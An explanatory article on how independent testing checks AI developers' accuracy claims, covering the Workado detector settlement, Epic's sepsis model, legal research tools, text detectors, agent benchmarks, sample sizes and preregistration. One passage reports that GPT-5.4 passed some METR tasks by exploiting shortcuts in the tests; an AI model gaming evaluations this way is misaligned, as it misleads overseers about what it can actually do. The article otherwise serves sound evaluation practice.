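# How third-party testing can close the gap between AI developers' accuracy claims and real performance

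## What an accuracy claim says, and how far such claims have missed

An accuracy claim is a developer's public statement of how well its artificial intelligence (AI) system works, such as what share of sepsis cases an alarm catches or how often a legal research assistant gets the law right. People who measure the same systems in real use often get lower figures, sometimes much lower. In third-party testing, someone who neither made the system nor is buying it measures its performance. Drug makers and car makers have faced outside tests for decades, but the practice is new in AI, and developers and testers still disagree about who may test what and who sets the terms.

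Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, advertised that its text detector could tell human writing from machine writing with 98 percent accuracy. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with the company. The FTC's consumer protection director said the product "did no better than a coin toss," and the agency, citing independent testing, put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53 percent.

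According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build the model behind its detector. It used a free one from the internet, which students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students wanted to detect machine-written academic prose, so they trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and posted the results. The FTC alleges that Workado took its 98.3 percent from the academic results and ran no tests of its own, although it sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other plain prose. On a mix of human and machine writing from outside academia, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent. The 53 percent figure (53.2 before rounding) is the share of machine-written, non-academic passages that the model detected.

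The FTC's headline figure of 53.2 percent is therefore not accuracy in the strict sense. If the 74.5 and the 53.2 come from the same test, and that test was half human and half machine writing, the model must have correctly left about 96 percent of the human writing unflagged, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half of it. The "independent testing" was also independent only of Workado, since the people who ran it had made the model. Neither point justifies Workado's accuracy claim. The FTC also alleges that Workado falsely told customers the model had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, and may no longer advertise accuracy figures without evidence for them.

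### Who tests, and what they measure

A developer that tests its own product runs a first-party test, as the Norwegian students did. A customer runs a second-party test. For example, a hospital might let a sepsis alarm score its patients silently for some months before deciding whether to switch it on. In a third-party test, the tester is neither the developer nor a customer, such as a university team that compares commercial text detectors it has no plans to buy.

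Several other terms come up whenever people argue about a result.

- *Accuracy* is the share of all items that a system gets right. A detector that sorts 745 of 1,000 passages correctly is 74.5 percent accurate.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it catches. For Workado's detector, on machine-written text from outside academia, this was 53.2 percent.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. A detector that wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 human essays has a specificity of 99 percent, or equivalently a false positive rate of 1 percent.
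- A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A bank of 200 legal questions with a marking scheme is one.
- A *held-out test set* consists of items that neither the developer nor the system's training data has contained. An exam paper that the examiner keeps locked up until the day is the everyday version.
- *External validation* means measuring a system on data from places or people its developer did not use, for instance running a model built on three hospitals' records on the patients of a fourth.

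A claim also has conditions of use, meaning the users, inputs and setting for which it is supposed to hold. Workado's claim was supposed to hold for marketers and other writers pasting in ordinary prose, possibly from GPT-4, Claude or Bard. The students had not trained their model on text from any of those three.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

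The area under the curve (in full, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The measure does not depend on where a hospital sets the alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but does not show how many alarms the staff will face.

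In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the figure on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and got 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis (67 percent) and raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalizations. About one in eight of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis. Sensitivity was 33 percent and specificity 83 percent. Researchers rarely quote plain accuracy for a rare condition because a model can score well without detecting any cases. Here, a model that never raised an alarm would have been right 93 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the sepsis model.

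In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article on the study, co-author Karandeep Singh gave two reasons why the study measured 0.63 when Epic had claimed 0.76 or better. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model that raises its score once a doctor already suspects sepsis looks accurate by that standard but doesn't help anyone. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Later work found that the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only the data from before patients had received treatment or tests, as the university reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection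 may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its sums wrong. He said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. That seems fair, and it is a more awkward finding than simple error, because a hospital reading "0.76 to 0.83" had no way to guess which definition lay underneath. (Michigan Medicine was itself a user of the model, so in strict terms this was a second-party test that the staff published. Much of the best outside evidence on hospital AI is of this kind.)

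The 2021 result applies to an older version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a rebuilt version, which hospitals can tune on their own records, and reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's claim held up in this study, whose lead author had also criticized the earlier version.

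All four health systems had tuned the model first, so this good result does not cover a hospital that installs it untuned. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, which removed 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of the remaining cases, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still running the first version in August 2025.

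*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside studies of Epic's other tools and compared the results with the areas under the curve that Epic had reported to its customers.

| Epic tool | Epic's figure | Pooled outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
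| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Patient no-show | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed almost exactly as Epic had reported across seven studies and 542,983 patients. The other tools fell short, though some by less than the table suggests. Two of the three end-of-life studies looked only at cancer patients, for whom predicting death is a different and probably harder task. The third covered all adults over 65 and found 0.82. Results for the deterioration index also ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 at individual sites, so a hospital could buy a tool whose claim is accurate on average and still get a poor result.

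### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Hallucinations are false statements that a language model makes fluently. Lawyers have good reason to fear them, since courts have punished several lawyers for citing cases that do not exist. By early 2024, the big legal publishers were selling AI research assistants that search the publisher's own database before answering, and were advertising this as the way to prevent hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations," and Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content, but neither company published evidence for its claim.

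In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote or collected just over 200 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, and pasted them one by one into the products. They graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. A fourth person, working only from the written criteria, graded 48 of the answers again and agreed with the original grades 85 percent of the time.

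LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about one in six. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on a third. Thomson Reuters's other product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on about as many questions as Lexis+ AI, but it failed to give a full, sourced answer to 62 percent of them, so the share of hallucinations among the answers it did give was far higher. Many of the errors were hard to spot without opening the case. For example, Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a point of federal law.

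The tools did best on the 22 questions that rested on a false premise, and worse on the kinds of question that lawyers bring in daily work, so a vendor could not easily blame the results on trick questions. A vendor would have a stronger objection to the study's definition of hallucination. LexisNexis's slogan was about linked citations, and a citation can be real and correctly linked while the sentence before it misdescribes the case. On that narrow reading, the study does not refute the slogan. Probably few lawyers read it so narrowly, though, and the companies' marketing often left "hallucination" undefined.

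These figures describe products as they stood in the spring of 2024. A newer test covers different products. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions from law firms to three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT. Its *VLAIR* reported that the legal tools were accurate on 78 to 81 percent of the questions and ChatGPT on 80 percent. On a combined score that also counted sources and presentation, all four beat a group of lawyers working without AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. The scores are encouraging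 about what such tools can now do, but they come only from companies willing to have them published, and they don't show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool has improved.

AI hallucinations are still a problem in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also cites an October 2026 case in which someone admitted filing propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker's count rises as use grows, so it doesn't measure the error rate. But the paper also cites measurements across eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently.

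### Text detectors since Workado

Workado's detector is a poor guide to what the best detectors can do today. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, the researchers collected about 2,000 human passages of six kinds, from news articles to résumés, and had four language models write counterparts. Only Pangram, a commercial detector, could keep wrongful flags to 5 in 1,000 human passages without losing accuracy elsewhere. The open-source detector misclassified up to 78 percent of human text.

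Sellers of AI-text detectors advertise false positive rates below 1 percent, and outside testers have repeatedly confirmed the claim. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the research abstracts tested from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), and 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

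These results support a claim about specificity for text that people wrote unaided, but not a similar claim about sensitivity. In the language model turnover study, Pangram labeled between 26 percent (social sciences) and 45 percent (health sciences) of the abstracts that a language model had rewritten as fully human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that both detectors missed more than 96 percent of machine rewrites that had gone through a further step to make them sound human. It also reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human abstracts that AI had lightly polished. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on whether a polished abstract counts as AI writing, which is for a journal or school to decide rather than the vendor.

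Even the false positive rate depends on how the user reads the output. GPTZero labels a text "AI," "human" or "mixed" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts counted as accusations. The "below 1 percent" figure was true under other conditions and does not apply to a university that treats every "mixed" label as cheating.

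### Why the claimed and the measured figures differ

The most common cause in these cases is test data that differs from the data in real use. Workado's 98.3 percent may well be correct for research abstracts. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. According to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained, the model's scores at the nine hospitals in that research ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. An outside test is very good at catching this problem if the tester draws the sample from the conditions of use. Testers can also choose unrepresentative data, and a study of cancer patients alone is a weak check on a claim about patients in general.

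A developer can also choose a flattering metric, or run the test several times and report the best run. The choice of metric alone can change a result substantially. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored the second Epic model twice on the same 31,951 hospitalizations. The area under the curve was 0.86 when each patient counted once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when predictions were counted hour by hour, as staff would see them, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) kept the method fixed and changed the definition of sepsis. Three commonly used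 definitions gave 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Neither study did anything improper, and a developer could defend any of the five figures.

An outsider with the raw scores can recompute the result under each metric and see how much of the claim still holds. Discarded runs are harder to prove, because the tester sees only that a new run scores lower than the published one, which could have other explanations. Contamination, where test items or their answers have leaked into the training data, is also hard to prove. A model may score suspiciously lower on new questions, but proof usually requires examining the training data.

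Accuracy figures also go out of date. A developer may change the system after a test while the old figure continues to circulate. For example, anyone who quotes 0.63 against Epic's current sepsis model is unfairly judging it by an earlier version's result. A figure can also go out of date when the system stays the same but the conditions it works in change. Pangram's misses depended strongly on which version of a language model had written the text, so a detector's sensitivity figure becomes less reliable when a new model comes out. Detecting these changes requires repeated outside tests, each labelled with a date and version number.

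Finally, a developer may state something false. A test can show that a figure is wrong, but not that the company knew it. The FTC did not have to show that Workado knew, because it charged that the claim was false or misleading, *or* that the company lacked adequate support for it at the time. Someone who could only paste text into the detector and read the verdicts could have found the 53 percent figure in an afternoon. Poor results on blog posts might also have raised suspicion about the statement on blog posts and Wikipedia, but the complaint's evidence on that statement is about how the students had built the model.

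## Turning a claim into a test that can fail it

Suppose a company advertises its detector for AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. An outside tester runs 400 texts through it, and it labels 372 of them correctly, which is 93 percent. The company can answer that the tester used the wrong kind of texts, that some of the tester's labels were mistaken, or that the low score was due to chance. Any of these might be true. The tester does best to settle these questions before running the test, because any choice made after the results are known will look like an excuse for the detector or an attack on it.

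### Writing the claim down

A claim that a test can refute specifies a task, conditions of use, a metric and a threshold. The developer of an invented AI-text detector might claim, "Version 4, at its default settings, correctly labels at least 98 percent of English blog posts and product descriptions of 150 to 1,000 words, half written by people without AI help and half by four popular chatbots." The tester also needs a rule for scoring in-between verdicts such as GPTZero's "mixed."

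The half-and-half mix is easy to leave out, but it alone can change the measured accuracy. A detector that catches 88 percent of machine texts and clears 98 percent of human ones is 93 percent accurate on an even mix. If only one text in twenty is machine-written, the same detector is 97.5 percent accurate, which the company could legitimately round up to 98.

Companies seldom publish a claim this specific, so the tester usually has to write one based on the advertising and how customers use the product. It makes sense to send the company a draft. If the company replies that it meant only research abstracts, that is important for customers to know even before the test begins.

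### Science questions and "reasoning"

Some claims are hard to turn into a test they could fail. In the Stanford policy brief *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking exactly what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get 65 percent right. Some AI developers have presented high scores as evidence of graduate-level "scientific reasoning."

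The brief finds that GPQA mostly supports the narrow claim that a model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. To claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences, a developer would need further evidence from fields such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without answer choices. GPQA offers little support for a claim of general reasoning ability, which would require tests of many types of reasoning, comparisons with established reasoning tests, and good results outside science, such as on logic puzzles.

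A tester can measure a criterion directly but can only infer a construct. Accuracy on a set of chemistry questions is a criterion, and "reasoning" is a construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the longer paper behind the brief, argues that a developer's claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the tester measured.

GPQA scores can still be evidence of something broader. The longer paper notes that methods which improve results on several benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks. But someone has to measure that link for the claim in question rather than rely on intuition. When the US standards agency NIST analyzed 22 models on a subset of GPQA, it found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for the models (NIST's *New Report*, 2026). Success on questions that are hard for PhD students is therefore weak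 evidence that a model is as good as a PhD student.

When a developer makes a claim about reasoning, a tester can ask which measurable result would count against it. If the developer has no answer, the tester can still test a narrower claim and say plainly that it is narrower.

### Choosing the texts and the labels

The tester should draw texts at random from the population that the conditions of use describe. For the human half, blog posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot writing, but their topics and style are dated. Paying people to write under supervision produces current texts but costs far more. For the machine half, the tester can give each of the four chatbots 50 titles taken from the human posts, so that the detector can't succeed by topic alone. One text per author is a sensible limit, since ten posts by the same blogger add little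 information beyond the first.

Random sampling is rare in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17 percent drew any of their items at random. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. One benchmark in the review reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

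Labeling texts to test a detector is mostly record-keeping, because the tester knows where each text came from. Labeling is harder for other tasks, as the dispute over the onset of sepsis showed. In the study of legal research tools, graders agreed 85 percent of the time, which was good enough for the large error rates found there. That level of agreement would be far too low for testing a claim of 98 percent accuracy, because the graders would disagree much more often than the claim allows the tool to err.

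The usual remedy is to have two qualified people label each case without seeing the system's output, bring in a third when they disagree, and publish how often the first two agreed. Neither the developer nor a competitor should do the labeling alone. Testers increasingly use a language model to grade outputs, which is cheap and fast. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises testers to check such a grader against human judgments on a representative sample.

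### How many texts

A detector that is 98 percent accurate would get 392 of 400 texts right on average. Results vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.98 × 0.02) = 2.8 texts. About 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or about 5.5 texts, so a score must be at least 387 to be compatible with the claim. The tester can calculate this cutoff before the test and register it publicly with the rest of the plan.

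The sample must also be big enough to catch a false claim. With 100 texts, a detector needs 96 correct to pass, and one whose true accuracy is 93 percent would do so about one time in six. With 400 texts, it would pass about one time in a thousand. Small shortfalls are much harder to detect. A detector with a true accuracy of 97 percent would pass the 400-text test about two times in three, and the tester would need roughly 1,750 texts for a four-in-five chance of catching it. Four hundred texts is therefore a reasonable sample if the suspected gap is several points, but too small if it is a single point.

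### Running each text more than once

Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input. Setting a model's "temperature," which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says outputs can still vary because of how the provider groups users' requests for processing. It recommends several trials per item, with a small pilot first to limit costs.

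Repeating a test on the same texts shows how consistent a system is, but it can't replace testing on more texts. Suppose the detector always gets 360 of the 400 texts right, always gets 16 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 24 right. Its average accuracy is 93 percent, and a single run has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Averaging endless repeats on the same texts would only reduce that margin to about 2.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which texts the tester drew. A tester who runs 400 texts five times and reports a sample of 2,000 overstates the precision of the result.

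### What 372 out of 400 shows

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. It includes every true accuracy *p* for which the observed score would be unsurprising, meaning that the score lies within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. For 93 percent on 400 texts, the condition is

(0.93 − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 400.

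Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

1.0096*p*² − 1.8696*p* + 0.8649 ≤ 0,

which holds for *p* between 0.901 and 0.951. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 90.1 to 95.1 percent. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The claimed 98 percent lies well outside the interval, so the tester rejects the claim. The detector got 372 texts right, which is 20 fewer than the claim predicts, or about seven standard deviations. A detector that was 98 percent accurate would do this badly less than once in ten million tests. The tester can now dismiss bad luck, one of the company's three replies. The interval has no bearing on the other two, because it measures only the chance variation in which texts were drawn and wouldn't reveal the problem even if half the labels were wrong.

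A score above the line would not have proved the claim either. With 390 correct, the interval would run from 95.5 to 98.6 percent, a range that includes both 96 and 98 percent. For the whole interval to lie above 98 percent, the detector would have to get at least 398 right. Requiring that seems unfair to a company whose claim is exactly true, so the most that testers can honestly report is often that the test did not contradict the claim.

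The interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the tester wants to measure. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Customers will paste in their own texts, so generalized accuracy matters here, and it has a wider interval. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that one is better in general. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

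### When AI-written text is rare

An editor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, and that depends on how common AI-written text is. Suppose the 28 errors split evenly, so the detector caught 186 of the 200 AI-written texts and cleared 186 of the 200 human ones. Its sensitivity and specificity are then both 93 percent. Now suppose it checks 10,000 texts, 5 percent of which are AI-written.

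| | As claimed (98%) | As measured (93%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts flagged, of 500 | 490 | 465 |
| Human texts flagged, of 9,500 | 190 | 665 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 41% |

Even if the claim were true, more than one in four flags would be on an innocent writer's work. At the measured rates, most flags are wrong. The gap between the claimed and measured figures is only five points, but it more than triples the number of people wrongly accused.

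In general, if a share *r* of texts is AI-written, the share of flags that are right is

*r* × sensitivity / [*r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)].

When *r* is small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on specificity. The tester measured specificity on only 200 human texts, so its interval runs from 88.6 to 95.8 percent. That uncertainty alone means the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 30 to 54 percent. If flags lead to accusations, the tester should probably collect many more human texts than machine ones.

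Drawing all 400 texts at the natural rate would give the tester only 20 machine texts, too few to measure sensitivity with any precision. Plain accuracy would also be as uninformative as it is for sepsis.

### Agents that use tools

Unlike a text detector, which takes an input and returns a verdict, an AI agent works through a task in many steps, for example by browsing the web or running code. How well it does depends partly on the software around the model, which researchers call a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and controls when it retries.

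A model's score on CORE-Bench can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent. The benchmark asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests agents independently, reported a score of 42 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 using the project's scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The team tested it there and got 78 percent, as it reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025.

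| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 in one scaffold and loses badly in the other. Higher spending doesn't explain the reversal, because the better Opus 4.5 run cost $87 and the worse one $169, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The team was unsure of the cause and suggested Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for its own software.

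*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem across 22 benchmarks. It estimated how far each ranking reflects lasting differences in performance, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an infinite number of tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty came from having tried so few scaffolds. An accuracy claim about an agent should therefore name the whole system, and a tester who has tried only one scaffold should not report a result about "the model."

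Scores also depend on how much computing the agent may use, which testers usually count in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. Extra computing made no difference on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work, as they can with code. If a score is still rising at the limit, it is a lower bound on what the agent can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting scores over a range of limits and comparing models at the same limit.

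The number of attempts matters just as much. An agent that succeeds on half its tries at a task will succeed at least once in five tries 97 percent of the time, and on all five only 3 percent of the time. A developer could advertise the 97 percent as the share of tasks its agent "can solve," but a customer who runs each task once will see it succeed only 50 percent of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring consistency separately. They compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026)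 recommends setting a minimum acceptable result for each such measure before the runs begin, and not merging the measures into one score.

### How hard to try on the system's behalf

Testers have to decide how much effort to put into getting good performance out of an agent, a process that they call elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) ties the answer to the claim. To find out what a system can do at its best, a tester should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare systems, the tester should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. (The playbook also covers safeguards, where the tester should match the strongest credible attacker.)

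In this playbook, OpenAI advises others on how to test its models, and it gains when testers work hard to get high scores from them. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software. That is fair, since many customers use Codex, but Codex probably also suits OpenAI's models. The playbook also includes evidence that is awkward for the company. The evaluation group METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

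The advice to use the strongest setup also comes mainly from safety testing, where the greater worry is underestimating a dangerous ability. With an advertised accuracy figure, the greater worry is overestimating accuracy. If a developer's engineers spend a month tuning prompts and allow 100 million tokens per task, their score may be genuine but describe a product that nobody can buy. To test a claim made to customers, the tester should use the settings, instructions and budget that customers get. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closer to this by saying that tests should reflect, as far as practical, the conditions in which people will use the model. Its guide does not cover agents, although the Network says that many of the guide's practices apply to them too.

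If the tester tunes the setup, the guide requires using different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, though it says absolute numbers matter more than shares. With 400 texts, that split could leave only 100 for the final test, and a detector with 93 percent accuracy would then pass one time in six. It would be better to collect extra texts for tuning and keep all 400 for the test.

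### When the test is unfair to the developer

The company's other two replies, wrong texts and wrong labels, deserve a proper check, and with agents a poor setup joins them.

Testers can usually tell that a test was run under the wrong conditions by breaking down the score by type of input. If 25 of the detector's 28 errors were on texts shorter than 150 words, which the claim doesn't cover, the company can fairly insist that those texts be removed. If the errors are spread evenly over posts of every length and topic, the company can't blame the sample. The cancer-only studies of Epic's end-of-life index did test it under the wrong conditions.

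A poor test setup can produce the same low score as a poor product. One sign of a setup problem is a large jump in the score when only the scaffold changes, as on CORE-Bench. Reading the failed runs may reveal others, such as answers the scoring program couldn't parse, refusals, or missing files. The provider may also be serving a degraded version of the model, for example one compressed to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests checking on a few exploratory items that results roughly match the developer's published scores, and investigating large differences. This is good advice, but if the tester keeps adjusting the setup until the numbers agree, the developer's claim can't fail the test. To avoid this, the tester can reproduce the developer's figure on the developer's own test data, freeze the setup, and only then move to the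 new texts. If the detector then scores 98 percent on the old data and 93 on the new, the setup is unlikely to explain the drop.

When a detector is accurate, most wrong labels show up as apparent errors. For a detector that is really 98 percent accurate to score 93 percent, about 21 of the 400 labels would have to be wrong, and about 20 of the 28 apparent errors would be the tester's mistakes. One person can check 28 texts in a day. The tester should also recheck a random selection of the texts that the detector seemed to get right, because correcting labels only among the apparent errors can raise the score but never lower it.

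CORE-Bench had this fault as well. Its makers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within the range of variation they saw. When the three runs gave identical results, the scoring program allowed no variation and rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online, which raised the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78 to 95 percent. Nobody had noticed the errors while the best agents were scoring around 20 percent, because almost every failure was then a real one. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that such errors tend to surface only once systems are good enough to give right answers that the graders did not expect. A claim of 98 percent always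 implies a system that good, so a tester checking one should plan to examine every failure by hand.

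## Fixing the test plan before the results are known

A tester who has written down the claim, sampled the texts and worked out the pass mark can still spoil the test by changing one of them after seeing the score, and so can a developer who tests its own product. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. The tester publishes the plan and pass mark, with a date, before anyone knows a result.

Suppose a product does nothing useful, and its maker measures it in 20 independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the maker has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one success to advertise. With 60 measures, the chance is about 95 percent. Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures, but a maker can also use more than 60.

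A company can also get a passing result by repeating the whole test. A text detector that is 93 percent accurate has about a one in six chance of passing a 100-text test of the claim that it is 98 percent accurate. If the company quietly runs ten such tests on fresh texts, it has about an 84 percent chance of passing at least once.

AI testing involves many such choices, and trying another one costs pennies. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull a later estimate. Vaccaro varied the model, the instructions, the question, the handling of outliers and other choices, which gave 2,430 versions. Depending on the version, language models showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

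Testers can bias a result without being dishonest, because they tend to look for wrong labels when a score is surprisingly low but not when it matches what they expected. Outside testers also have an incentive to find failures, since a dramatic failure attracts more attention than a claim that held up.

### How drug trials came to require it

The US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that their journals would publish new trials only if the investigators had registered them before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005. A 2007 US law required registration for many trials of drugs and devices. It also requires investigators to report results, generally within a year of the trial's end, according to the law firm Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). Regulators didn't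 finish the detailed rules until 2016, and the reporting duty effectively began in January 2018, according to *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracking project by the Bennett Institute at Oxford.

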